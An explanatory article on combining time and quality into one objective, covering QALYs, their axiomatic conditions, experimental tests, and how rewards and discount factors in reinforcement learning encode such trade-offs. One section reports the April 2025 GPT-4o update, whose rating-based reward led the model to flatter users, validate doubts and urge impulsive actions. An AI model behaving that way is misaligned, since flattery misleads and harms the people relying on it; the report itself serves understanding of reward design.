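# Combining how long and how well people fare into one objective for AI systems

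## Two quantities and one number

A scalar objective is a single number that ranks outcomes from worse to better. Engineers build or train many AI systems to maximize such a number, and some of these numbers combine how long an outcome lasts with how good it is while it lasts. In medicine, for example, a patient might choose between two treatments. Treatment A gives 10 years of life at a quality of 0.9, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Treatment B gives 20 years at a quality of 0.5. Multiplying years by quality gives 9 for Treatment A and 10 for Treatment B, so Treatment B is better by this measure.

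Plan B is the right answer only if several assumptions hold. A year at 0.5 must be worth exactly half a year of full health, and the twentieth year must be worth as much as the first. Life at 0.5 must not become harder or easier to bear after fifteen years. The 0.5 must also be accurate, because lowering it by 10 percent, to 0.45, makes the two plans tie. Multiplying years by quality also has a less obvious consequence. If a new drug removed every remaining symptom under Plan A, the patient would spend all ten years in full health, but Plan A's total would rise only to 10, the same as Plan B's.

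Some patients would still choose Plan B, and it may well be right for them. But anyone who builds the multiplication into an AI system decides the question for every patient it advises. Economists have worked out when the multiplication is legitimate, as the next section describes.

### The quality-adjusted life year

Duration is how long an outcome lasts, such as years of life in medicine, minutes of use in an app, or time steps in a simulation. A quality weight is how much one unit of time in a given condition counts. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year in full health, or any combination of time and weight with the same product, such as two years at 0.5 or four years at 0.25. Most patients pass through several conditions, so Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, multiply the time in each condition by its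 weight and add the results. Time after death counts as zero. A few conditions have negative weights because people judge them worse than being dead, so more time in them lowers the total.

Turner and colleagues also cite a calculation for England that applies the product to a whole population. Life expectancy at birth was 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women. After the researchers weighted the years by the average quality of life at each age, the figures were 68.21 for men and 68.24 for women. The weighting reduced women's lead from more than three and a half years to about eleven days. Someone who saw only the weighted figures could not tell that women live longer, or that they spend more of their lives in poor health.

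The calculation is older than the term QALY. In 1968 Klarman, Francis and Rosenthal compared kidney transplants with dialysis and counted a year of life after a transplant as 25% better than a year on dialysis, as *Problematic cost–utility analysis of interventions for behavior problems in children and adolescents* recounts. MacKillop and Sheard (2018) write in *Quantifying life* that the first use of the term is disputed, and they credit Bush, Fanshel and Chen's 1972 analysis of a tuberculosis testing programme. Meanwhile, British researchers were scoring hospital patients on a scale that gave perfect health a value of 497, which had no obvious meaning. In 1982 the economist Alan Williams proposed combining quality of life with life expectancy, using the scale from 0 to 1 that is now standard. Health agencies use QALYs to compare treatments for different diseases when all of them are paid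 for from one budget. A 1986 BBC programme illustrated this with a fictional health authority that could spend £200,000 to gain 10 QALYs from dialysis, 266 from hip replacements or 1,197 from anti-smoking messages. The best-known user today is NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to pay for. It calculates the cost of each additional QALY from a new treatment and, since April 2026, has compared that cost with a range of £25,000 to £35,000 that follows from a government decision.

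### Reward, return and utility

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent acts and receives a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from that point on, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the average return as large as possible. If each time step is one year and the reward is the quality weight, the return is the patient's QALY total. Plan A gives a reward of 0.9 a year for ten years and nothing afterwards, for a return of 9. Plan B gives 0.5 a year for twenty years, for a return of 10.

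Designers usually add a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1. They multiply the next step's reward by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. At γ = 0 the agent pursues only the immediate reward, and at γ = 1 there is no discounting. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the technical reason that discounting keeps the return finite when a task has no end. It adds that γ can also represent an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at every step. Either way, discounting gives the agent an incentive to hurry. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

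Economists also discount the future. NICE's standard methods discount future health effects at 3.5% a year, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.966. In the running example, with γ = 0.97 and the first year counted at face value, Plan A is worth 7.88 and Plan B 7.60. Plan A now wins, although the assumed quality of life under each plan hasn't changed.

"Utility function" is the most general of these terms. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers all use it for a formal measure of value, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It may score a whole life at once, by any rule. For example, it could give extra credit for a life that improves towards the end, or rank ten good years above any number of poor ones. A return is narrower, because it must be built from rewards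 that the agent collects one step at a time. Health economists also call the quality weight of a single condition its "utility", as NICE's manual does throughout, so the same word can mean one factor in the product or the value of the entire outcome.

For many tasks, such as giving a worried parent a helpful answer, nobody can write the reward down as a formula. Developers therefore collect human judgements and use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a system in three parts. People first choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Finally, they train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The method also works outside language. In 2017,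 Christiano and colleagues had people compare short segments of behaviour in Atari games and simulated robotics, and trained reward predictors on their answers.

A reward model of this kind draws on many judgements of quality but few of duration. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) objects that people rate one response at a time, so the score never reflects consequences that build up over weeks or months. The paper asks developers to state whose welfare a system optimises and over what horizon. A QALY analyst has to answer the second question, because the calculation multiplies quality of life by a number of years.

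### Where the number sits in an AI system

A builder can write the number by hand as a reward. Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that plans blood-pressure treatment. Each year's reward is the quality weight of the patient's condition minus a small penalty for the burden of taking medicine. The agent picks one of 21 intensities of treatment every year, from no drugs to five, until the simulated patient dies. With γ at 0.97, its return is a count of discounted QALYs. Every part of this objective is visible, so a doctor can see that a full dose of medication subtracts 0.002 a year, or about seventeen and a half hours of full health, and argue that the figure is too low.

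The number can also come from people's judgements, without anyone stating it explicitly. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI said the change weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Nobody at the company had to decide how much honesty to trade for a more pleasant reply, but the ratings still contained an exchange rate between the two, which the model could learn.

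The third place is outside training, in the metric a company uses to choose between versions of a system. OpenAI released that same update based on positive test results, even though some experts had raised concerns about its way of talking, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after launch. No model trains directly on such a metric, but a company that tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one each time is still optimising the metric, only more slowly and with people doing the selecting.

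Metrics used to make choices also show why people add a quality term. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives the example of judging scientists by how many papers they publish. The count goes up, but average quality probably goes down, because researchers submit redundant, partial or preliminary results instead of writing one thorough article. A video service that counts only minutes watched risks the same problem. Valued watchtime, which credits viewing that people say was worth their time, is an attempt to put quality back in.

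### Two fields that seldom met

Health economics and machine learning developed mostly separately. Health economists had to divide a fixed budget and defend the result to doctors and ministers, while machine-learning researchers needed a number that an algorithm could increase. The two fields meet in treatment planning. Chen and Marrero's work is one example, and ten years earlier *A Markov Decision Process Model to Guide Treatment of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms* (2016) used QALYs to compare treatment policies. Both works take the QALY unchanged from medicine and use it as a reward. It is much harder to find work that examines a chatbot's reward model as an economist would examine a quality weight. Many of the comparisons in later sections are therefore inferences from one field to the other with no published study behind them, and each is identified as an inference where it appears.

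Health agencies rarely ask each patient to put a number on a condition. Turner and colleagues explain that patients instead fill in a questionnaire about things like pain and mobility, and an algorithm based on a survey of the general public converts the answers into a single weight. This suggests that the algorithm does the same job as a reward model, since both take preferences from a limited group of people and extend them to cases the group never considered. If so, an old dispute in health economics applies to both. Economists still disagree about whether the weights should come from patients who live with a condition or from members of the public who imagine it. A chatbot developer has a similar choice between the people who use the system and the raters it pays to compare answers. However, a health agency can publish its scoring rule and let outsiders check any weight by hand, whereas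 a reward model is usually a large neural network, and outsiders can find out what it rewards only by testing it.

### What the builder has to decide

Building an objective from duration and quality requires five decisions. They come in this order because an early mistake is hard to repair later.

1. Which formula? Straight multiplication makes Plan B's second ten years worth as much as its first ten. The builder may prefer a formula in which extra time adds less and less, and that can be enough to put Plan A ahead.
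2. How does value accumulate over time? An agent collects its reward in steps, so the builder has to find a reward for each step, and a discount factor, that together add up to the intended formula. The reversal at γ = 0.97 shows how easily a technical setting can overrule a considered judgement.
3. What does the quality scale mean, and where is its zero? With zero at "as bad as being dead", Plan B's twenty years are worth 10. Move the zero up to what used to be 0.5 and they are worth nothing, while Plan A keeps a total of 4. Minutes spent in an app have no equivalent of death to fix the point.
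4. Who supplies the weights? Patients, the general public, users and paid raters can all give different numbers for the same condition, and a language model can now produce numbers of its own.
5. Which tests come before release? The builder needs to know what exchange rate between time and quality the finished system really applies, what happens when a capable optimiser pushes the number as high as it will go, and which people do worse as a result.

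## When multiplying time by quality is justified

Multiplying duration by quality ranks outcomes correctly only for people whose preferences meet certain conditions. For health that stays the same until death, *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality* (Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson, 1997) reduces these conditions to two, with a proof short enough to give in full.

### The proof

Write (Q, T) for living T years in health state Q and then dying. The proof takes place within expected utility theory, in which every outcome has a utility U(Q, T) and a person ranks gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. It then adds two conditions:

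- **Risk neutrality over duration.** With quality held fixed, the person is indifferent between a gamble over lengths of life and the gamble's average length for certain. Under Plan A, a coin toss between 5 and 15 years at 0.9 would be exactly as good as the promised 10.
- **The zero-condition.** At a duration of zero, all health states are equally good.

The argument has four steps.

1. Fix a health state Q and consider a gamble that gives T years with probability p and S years otherwise. Its expected utility is pU(Q, T) + (1 − p)U(Q, S).
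2. Risk neutrality makes this equal to the utility of the average, U(Q, pT + (1 − p)S). Because the equality holds for every T, S and p, the graph of utility against years is a straight line. So U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q)T, where V(Q) is the slope and C(Q) is the height of the line at zero years.
3. So far each health state can have its own slope and its own starting height. The zero-condition makes U(Q, 0), which is C(Q), the same for every state.
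4. Subtracting one constant from all utilities changes no choice between gambles. Subtract the common C, and U(Q, T) = V(Q)T is left.

The converse also holds, because straight lines through the origin satisfy both conditions. So within expected utility theory, the linear product form is correct if and only if the two conditions hold.

Step 3 needs the zero-condition because risk neutrality alone would allow one health state to have the utility 3 + 0.5T and a healthier one 0.9T. A person with these utilities would prefer the worse health for any life shorter than seven and a half years. The zero-condition rules this out. Bleichrodt and colleagues call the condition self-evident in medicine, because zero years in good health and zero years in poor health are both immediate death. That leaves risk neutrality as the assumption to debate.

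How much a person values later years relative to earlier ones decides between Plan A and Plan B. Gambles are a way to measure this, even though the lengths of both plans are certain. A person who would rather have 10 years for certain than a coin toss between nothing and 20 seems to value the second ten years less than the first.

### The older conditions, and why they follow

The usual justification for the QALY came from *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein, 1980), which combined risk neutrality with two other conditions. Mutual utility independence means that a person's choices among gambles over length of life are the same in every health state, and their choices among gambles over health are the same at every length of life. Constant proportional trade-off means that a person would give up the same fraction of their remaining life for a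 given improvement in health, however much life remains. For example, a patient who would exchange 20 years at quality 0.5 for 10 healthy years would also exchange 2 years at that quality for 1 healthy year.

Both properties follow from the product V(Q)T. If duration is fixed at T, then T multiplies every outcome of a gamble over health, so it can't change which gamble has the higher average. The same is true of V(Q) when quality is fixed. For constant proportional trade-off, let q be the fraction for which a person is indifferent between qT years in full health and T years in state Q. Then V(Q)T = V(full health) × qT. T cancels, so q = V(Q)/V(full health), which is the same at every duration.

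Bleichrodt and colleagues stress that a critic who accepts risk neutrality and the zero-condition cannot consistently reject the older conditions. If people violate constant proportional trade-off in a test, the result also counts against risk neutrality. People can satisfy it without being risk neutral, however, because some curved utility functions satisfy it too.

The older conditions also fail for health states worse than death. No number of healthy years is as bad as time spent in such a state, so no fraction q exists. *The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) proves the theorem without this restriction. Risk neutrality and the zero-condition still imply the form V(Q)T, with V(Q) negative for such states.

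### When later years count for less

Someone who rejects risk neutrality can still multiply, using the general product form V(Q) × L(T), where L(0) = 0 and L may flatten out as the years accumulate. Miyamoto and colleagues showed that this form needs only the zero-condition and a weaker requirement on gambles than risk neutrality. A risk-neutral person considers a 50 percent chance of 20 years, with immediate death as the alternative, as good as 10 years for certain. The general form allows any percentage, say 61, provided that the person gives the same one in every health state except those exactly as good as being dead, in which the length of life makes no difference.

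If constant proportional trade-off also holds, L must be a power function, T^r. Plan A is then worth 0.9 × 10^r and Plan B 0.5 × 20^r. Dividing both by 10^r leaves 0.9 against 0.5 × 2^r, so Plan B wins only if 2^r is greater than 1.8, which requires r to be above about 0.85. Yearly discounting gives L a different curve, and Plan B then wins only if γ is above about 0.978.

| Form of L(T) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan B wins if |
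|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, T | 9 | 10 | always, at these weights |
| Power, T^r, with r = 0.72 | 4.72 | 4.32 | r is above about 0.85 |
| Yearly discounting, γ = 0.97 | 7.88 | 7.60 | γ is above about 0.978 |

If both durations are halved, to 5 years at 0.9 for Plan A and 10 years at 0.5 for Plan B, a power function ranks the plans as before, since only the ratio of the durations matters. Discounting with γ at 0.97 reverses the ranking, with Plan B now scoring 4.38 and Plan A 4.24. This is why Broome (1993), in *Qalys*, objects to constant proportional trade-off as a general principle, since it rules out discounting and people commonly discount.

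Flattening L without changing the weights can give the wrong answer, depending on how the weights were obtained. The threshold of 0.85 assumes that 0.9 and 0.5 are values of V(Q) in the formula. They may instead have come from asking people how many healthy years they would accept in place of a longer time in worse health. *The Validity of QALYs* (Bleichrodt and Johannesson, 1997) shows that such weights must also be raised to the power r. Plan A is then worth 9^r and Plan B 10^r, so Plan B wins for every positive r.

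### Adding instead of multiplying

An objective could instead score quality and duration separately and add the scores, a(Q) + b(T). Quality would then count even at zero duration. A patient who dies immediately "in excellent health" would score higher than one who dies immediately "in poor health", even though the two outcomes are identical.

Miyamoto and colleagues describe a thought experiment that shows the difference between adding time and quality and multiplying them. One gamble gives an even chance of 1 year in poor health or 25 years in excellent health. The other gives an even chance of 1 year in excellent health or 25 years in poor health. An additive objective has to score them equally, because each health level and each duration has the same probability in both. Hardly anyone would be indifferent, since good health is worth more to someone with 25 years to enjoy it. If poor health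 has a weight of 0.2 and excellent health a weight of 1, multiplying years by weight gives an expected score of 12.6 for the first gamble and 3 for the second.

The distinction matters to engineers because weighted sums are easy to write as rewards. If an app's reward is minutes watched plus a multiple of a predicted star rating, a video that nobody plays still adds to the reward through its predicted rating.

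### When quality changes along the way

Quality of life changes over most lifetimes, so the usual method is to multiply time by quality within each period and add the results. This requires a further assumption, additive separability, which means that the value of one period does not depend on what happens in the others.

Within expected utility theory, *Characterizing QALYs under a General Rank Dependent Utility Model* (Bleichrodt and Quiggin, 1997) derives the undiscounted sum from two conditions. Symmetry means that the order of the periods doesn't matter. Additive independence means that only the probabilities within each period matter, not how outcomes are combined across periods. For example, one coin toss might give either two good decades or two bad ones, while another gives either a good decade followed by a bad one or the reverse. Each decade has an even chance of being good in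 both tosses, so the sum values them equally, but a person who mainly wants to avoid twenty bad years would prefer the second.

Broome derives a sum without using gambles. He borrows the structure of Leonard Savage's derivation of expected utility, in which a person chooses between acts whose consequences depend on the state of the world. Broome replaces the states with times, the consequences with qualities of life, and the acts with whole lives of the maximum possible length. Savage's postulates then yield a weighted sum over times instead of states. The weight on each time replaces the probability of a state and acts as a discount factor.

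The argument depends most on Savage's "sure-thing principle", which is also the postulate Broome finds most dubious. Applied to a life, it means that if two lives are identical in some years, those years cannot affect which life is better. For example, whether a patient should prefer a mild pain for all of next year or a severe one for a month could not depend on whether the past ten years were agony or bliss.

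This covers only lives of equal length. To compare a life of 10 years with one of 20, Broome assumes that some quality of life is valueless, meaning that the person is indifferent between living through time at that quality and not living through it, however long and however good their life has been so far. He extends the shorter life by 10 years at that quality, which by assumption doesn't change its value, and compares the two lives as before. Setting the valueless quality to 0 makes the extra years drop out of the sum. The zero of the scale therefore has to be the valueless quality and can't be chosen by convention. If no quality is valueless in every life, the method can't compare lives of different lengths.

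Several objections apply to the sum itself. Broome objects that it doesn't reflect how evenly well-being is spread over time. Ten years at a steady 0.9 have the same total as ten years that alternate between 1 and 0.8, yet a person could reasonably think the steady life better, or worse. Another objection is that the sum doesn't depend on the order of good and bad periods. In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argues that a life that begins badly and improves can be better than one that begins well and declines, even if both contain the same total of momentary well-being, partly because later success can change the meaning of earlier hardship.

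There is some evidence that people care about the order of good and bad health. Lipman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y*, had 219 students compare twenty-year futures that began in full health and ended in chronic back pain with futures in the reverse order. They varied when the change in health came until each student was indifferent, which showed how much weight the student gave each part of the twenty years. The median student was close to neutral, but 89 students gave more weight to the later years, both for themselves and for an imagined ten-year-old, and only 4 were neutral in both cases. The researchers suggest that dread of a coming decline may explain the preference for good health later. This preference also fits Velleman's improving life, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

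Broome concedes more on evenness than on order. He suggests that the total may be acceptable "as a first approach", but acknowledges that it gives no value to evenness. He defends counting early and late years alike, because from the standpoint of a whole life all times belong equally to the person. He also admits that a given state of health may be worth more at one age than another, and that being active may matter more in a short life and freedom from pain more in a long one. This is a fair defence of the sum as a starting point, but how good an approximation it is depends on the size of its error, which Broome does not estimate.

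### What people choose

Risk neutrality is the easiest condition to test, and it usually fails. In a 1994 study of testicular cancer patients by Stiggelbout and colleagues, the median patient was indifferent between 4 years in good health for certain and an even chance of 10 years or immediate death. A risk-neutral patient would have been indifferent at 5 years. Under expected utility with a power function, the median answer implies an exponent r of about 0.76, which is low enough to favor Plan A.

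But the patient's answer has another possible explanation. Many experiments show that people don't weight chances in proportion to their probability, which expected utility theory requires them to do. If the patient treats a 50 percent chance as if it were 40 percent, then 4 years is the answer someone with linear utility would give, and Plan B wins after all. Bleichrodt and Quiggin had shown that the product form still holds in theories that allow such weighting. It then requires constant marginal utility, meaning that each added year is worth the same, instead of risk neutrality, so a person can be averse to gambles over life years and still value every year equally.

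To find out which explanation is right, Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), in *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, used a method in which the weighting of probabilities cancels out. Students imagined having one of two equally likely diseases. One treatment would give them 55 years of life if they had disease A and zero if they had disease B. The other would give them 45 years under disease A, and the students said how many years under disease B would make the two treatments equally good. The researchers then replaced the first treatment's zero with that answer and asked again, continuing this way for six questions in all. Each increase in years under disease B makes up for the same loss, 45 years instead of 55 under disease A, so each increase adds the same utility. If all years counted equally, the increases would be the same length.

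The steps got longer. The median answers for good health were 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years, so the last step was more than twice the first. Of the 49 students whose answers were usable, 59 percent had utilities that flattened out and 27 percent had linear ones. In a second experiment with 32 other students, at least three quarters had flattening utilities for years with back pain and for years with migraine. The median values of r were 0.72 for good health, 0.77 for back pain and 0.73 for migraine, all below the 0.85 required for Plan B. An exponential curve, which corresponds to constant discounting, fitted about as well. A builder therefore can't tell from these data which curve to use, even though the two can give different answers about shorter plans.

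Even after correcting for probability weighting, utility is not linear in duration. But Bleichrodt and Pinto found no significant difference in curvature between health states after correcting for multiple tests. This supports the general product form, although a sample of 32 students could easily be too small to detect a moderate difference.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2018), in *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss*, asked 104 students to imagine living to 70 and to consider gaining or losing years from there. For gains in full health, the median r was 0.96, which is almost linear, but no student was classified as linear. Utility flattened for 54 students and steepened for 50, and the two groups cancelled out in the median. For about three quarters of the students, whether utility flattened or steepened also depended on the health state. Lost years weighed about twice as much as gained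 ones. A product of time and quality can't represent this because it has no starting point from which to count a loss. These values of r describe years around a lifespan of 70, so they don't transfer directly to Plans A and B, but the results suggest that a formula fitted to the average person may describe few actual people.

Tests of constant proportional trade-off show a similar gap between group averages and individual answers. Bleichrodt and Johannesson asked 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam how many healthy years would be as good as 10 years, and then 30 years, with back pain or rheumatism. Healthy years as a fraction of years with the condition were the same on average for both durations, but only 39 students, or 23 percent, gave exactly the same fraction both times. Many had marked a range of answers between which they found it hard to choose. Counting any overlap as agreement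 raises the figure to 90 percent, which the researchers treat as an upper limit. Utility independence of quality from duration had less support. The same students' answers violated it, and only 13 percent satisfied it exactly.

Other studies have mixed results on how scores change as the time horizon grows. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) found that scores for arthritis tended to be lower when British participants considered their own remaining life expectancy instead of 10 years. The review *Time trade-off* (2013) reports that falling scores are somewhat more common, but some studies find rising ones.

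The most serious counterexample is maximal endurable time, the point after which more time in a bad state becomes worse than none. Miyamoto and colleagues recall a patient whose condition was almost intolerable but who wanted to live at least five more years, to see his son graduate from high school. For him, value rises until year five and then falls. No single L(T) can describe this, because L would have to peak at five years in his condition and keep rising in better ones. Researchers who survey people's choices between combinations of health and duration usually assume multiplication anyway, although *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (2026) notes that researchers dispute whether people evaluate the choices that way. If Plan B's 0.5 describes a condition endurable only for a limited time, neither the linear nor the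 general product is reliable, and the builder needs a separate curve for that condition.

### A minute of use instead of a year of life

All of these experiments concern years of life. Applying the conditions to software is an inference, and they do not all transfer equally well.

Risk neutrality over minutes means that a user is indifferent between an hour of a given quality and a coin toss between nothing and two hours of the same quality. Discounting at a few percent a year makes no difference on this scale. Fatigue does matter, and so does the chance that the second hour will cut into sleep. A builder who rewards quality times minutes still imposes risk neutrality, because training maximizes the average return. Using a flatter L for each session would be a simple correction.

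Constant proportional trade-off assumes that more time is a benefit, or at least that whether it helps or harms depends only on quality. In an app, it also depends on why the person came. Someone watching a comedy may want another twenty minutes, but someone asking a chatbot how to reset a router wants the answer as quickly as possible, so a longer conversation of the same quality is worse. One pair of functions V and L can't cover both cases unless "quality" includes the user's purpose.

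Separability, the assumption that the value of one period doesn't depend on the others, looks less plausible for minutes than for years. The last ten minutes of a detective film are worth little to someone who missed the rest, and a lesson that stops before the key step may be worth nothing. It is more plausible to add up the value of whole films or finished tasks than of minutes, just as it is more plausible to add up years of illness than hours.

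The zero-condition changes most. Miyamoto and colleagues defend it by arguing that "healthy for zero years" and "ill for zero years" describe the same physical outcome, so nobody can prefer one to the other. Miyamoto (1999), in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALY) Utility Models under Expected Utility*, adds the more intuitive argument that the difference between excellent and mediocre health matters a good deal over 5 years, less over 5 days and hardly at all over 5 seconds, so it should not matter at all when the duration is zero.

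Even in medicine, survey answers don't fit the physical argument neatly. Lipman and colleagues found that 17 percent of valuations put a state below death when respondents first had to choose immediate death explicitly, and 23 percent when they did not. They suggest that some people avoid immediate death whatever the alternative, which would make L jump at zero. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, recommend using duration to set the bottom of the scale instead, because respondents interpret "immediate death" in different ways. Neither paper refutes the physical argument, since people may be reacting to the thought of dying at once rather than to a duration of zero.

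The physical argument can fail when duration is measured in minutes of use. A video that someone never plays may still have shown them a disturbing thumbnail or broken their concentration with a notification. In that case, zero minutes of a disturbing video is a different event from zero minutes of a harmless one. Miyamoto's shrinking durations don't help either, because much of the value of information depends on what happens after the person has read it. If a chatbot's sentence gives the wrong dose of a medicine, reading it in one second instead of three would not make it a third as harmful.

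A pure product therefore misjudges brief but important interactions. A correct 10-second answer with a quality of 0.9 scores 9 quality-seconds, while a rambling one-minute answer with a quality of 0.5 scores 30. One remedy is to measure duration by how long the effects last, so that a wrong dose counts for the days of illness it causes. This keeps the zero-condition but requires data from outside the app. The other remedy is to stop the proof at its second step and keep C(Q) + V(Q)T. C(Q) is the value of having seen the item at all, and V(Q) is the value of each further minute, which may be negative for a question about a router. The builder then has to estimate two functions instead of one, and cannot estimate C(Q) directly from minutes watched.

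## Turning the formula into a reward that adds up over time

After choosing a formula for whole outcomes, a builder must still find step-by-step rewards that add up to it. This is simple for the QALY, because yearly rewards equal to the quality weight add up to the QALY total when γ = 1. If the steps are months, each reward is a twelfth of the weight. Death is an absorbing state, meaning one the patient can't leave, and every step there has a reward of 0.

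The sum stays finite without discounting because every patient eventually dies. It also works when lifespans are uncertain. Suppose that after each year under Plan A the patient has a 90 percent chance of living another, and so lives 10 years on average. The expected return V is this year's reward plus the expected return from later years if the patient survives. This gives V = 0.9 + 0.9 × V, where the first 0.9 is the quality weight and the second is the chance of survival, so V = 9. With a 95 percent chance under Plan B, V = 0.5 + 0.95 × V, so V = 10. These totals match those for patients who live exactly 10 and 20 years, because an agent that maximizes its average return is risk neutral over duration.

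*From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence* uses this kind of recursion to choose drug doses for older people with cancer. The patient is either fit or frail, the latest test result is either good or bad, and the dose is either full or reduced. The reward is the QALYs gained in each period, and the algorithm repeats the recursion until the values stop changing. The model's 15,798 visit records come from a synthetic cohort, so the study demonstrates the method but not a benefit to real patients. Chen and Marrero object to relying on the average alone, because two blood-pressure policies with the same expected QALYs can differ greatly in how much patients' outcomes vary. Their algorithm therefore also shifts the predicted outcomes of similar patients towards those of the best performer in the group.

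### Which preferences a reward can express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that every goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. This is the reward hypothesis, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences it covers. They start from histories, which are sequences of steps, and from a person's preferences between gambles over histories. The first four conditions are the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility:

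- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

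These axioms give every history a utility u, but they don't make u a sum of rewards. A fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, does. Write t·A for the history A with one more step, t, placed in front of it. The condition is that putting t in front of both A and B shrinks the difference in value between them to γ(t) times its former size, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues state it as indifference (∼) between two gambles, in which the fractions are probabilities:

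1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

With γ(t) = 1, both gambles are coin tosses. Let A be ten years of good health, B ten years of poor health, and t a year of severe pain. The first toss gives either the painful year followed by good health, or poor health alone. The second gives either the painful year followed by poor health, or good health alone. The condition requires a person to be indifferent between the tosses, because the painful year is equally likely in both. Someone who thinks that severe pain followed by a decade of poor health is worse than the sum of its parts would prefer the first toss, and no reward of this kind can represent that person's preferences.

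The main result takes only a few lines to derive. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define the reward r(t) as the utility of the step t alone. Now apply the condition with any history h as A and the empty history as B. The two gambles have equal expected utility, so u(t·h)/(1+γ(t)) = r(t)/(1+γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1+γ(t)). Multiplying by 1+γ(t) leaves

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Preferences fit this form if and only if they satisfy all five conditions.

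Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a similar result from a weaker-sounding condition called memorylessness, which means that the past cannot change how someone ranks possible futures. Their result gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Plain addition requires the stronger condition of additivity, under which the past also cannot change how strongly someone prefers one future to another. Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to setting γ(t) to 1 at every step, as a sum of QALYs does.

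The conditions for rewards closely resemble those for QALYs. The table pairs them based on an inference from the two sets of theorems, not a published result.

| QALY assumption | Counterpart for rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | None |
| Zero-condition | The empty history has a utility of 0 | Automatic for rewards, since a history without steps has no quality |
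| Additive separability | Temporal γ-indifference | The reward version lets a step reduce the weight of everything after it |
| The order of periods doesn't matter | γ = 1 at every step | Constant discounting makes order matter |
| Risk neutrality over duration | γ = 1, and the same reward for every year in a given condition | Constant discounting makes the agent averse to gambles over good years |
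| Constant proportional trade-off | Follows from the same two requirements | Constant discounting violates it |

An app can still give an item a fixed value, C(Q), in addition to a value per minute if the builder adds a one-off reward at the step when the item appears on screen.

With a constant γ, no reward that depends only on the patient's current condition can produce a duration curve that flattens like T^0.72. Bowling and colleagues point out that four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, because the builder can then define each reward as the change in utility from the latest step. For a patient whose condition stays the same, the only part of the history that matters is the number of years so far. The first year earns the full quality weight, the second 0.65 of it and the twentieth 0.31, and the totals match the 4.72 and 4.32 calculated earlier for Plans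 A and B. A reward that depends on the number of years can also represent a condition that someone could endure for only five years, by turning negative in the sixth.

The agent has to see this count as part of the patient's state, or it will receive different rewards in what looks like the same situation. The count must also never restart. If the software begins a new episode when the patient changes hospitals in year ten, the eleventh year will earn as much as the first.

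### How a discount factor changes the answer

With γ = 0.95 a year and the first year undiscounted, Plan A scores 7.22 and Plan B scores 6.42. Plan B would have to last about 25 years to match Plan A. At γ = 0.9, Plan A scores 5.86, and Plan B could never match it, because even an endless life at quality 0.5 would total only 5.

Engineers often choose γ for reasons unrelated to patients. Many algorithms learn by repeatedly applying the recursion to their own estimates, and a γ below 1 shrinks the error with each pass, which guarantees that the estimates converge. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, notes that such guarantees require discount factors but that discounting makes the resulting values hard to interpret. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, distinguishes discounting as part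 of the task from discounting as a tool for optimization, but an algorithm with only one γ must use the same value for both. Plan B scores higher when γ is 0.99, and Plan A scores higher when it is 0.95. An engineer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95 because training is unstable has therefore also decided that ten extra years at quality 0.5 aren't worth the loss of quality in the first ten.

The length of a step also matters, because γ applies once per step. A γ of 0.99 reduces the weight of next year by 1 percent if steps are years, but it reduces the weight of next week by about 82 percent if steps are hours.

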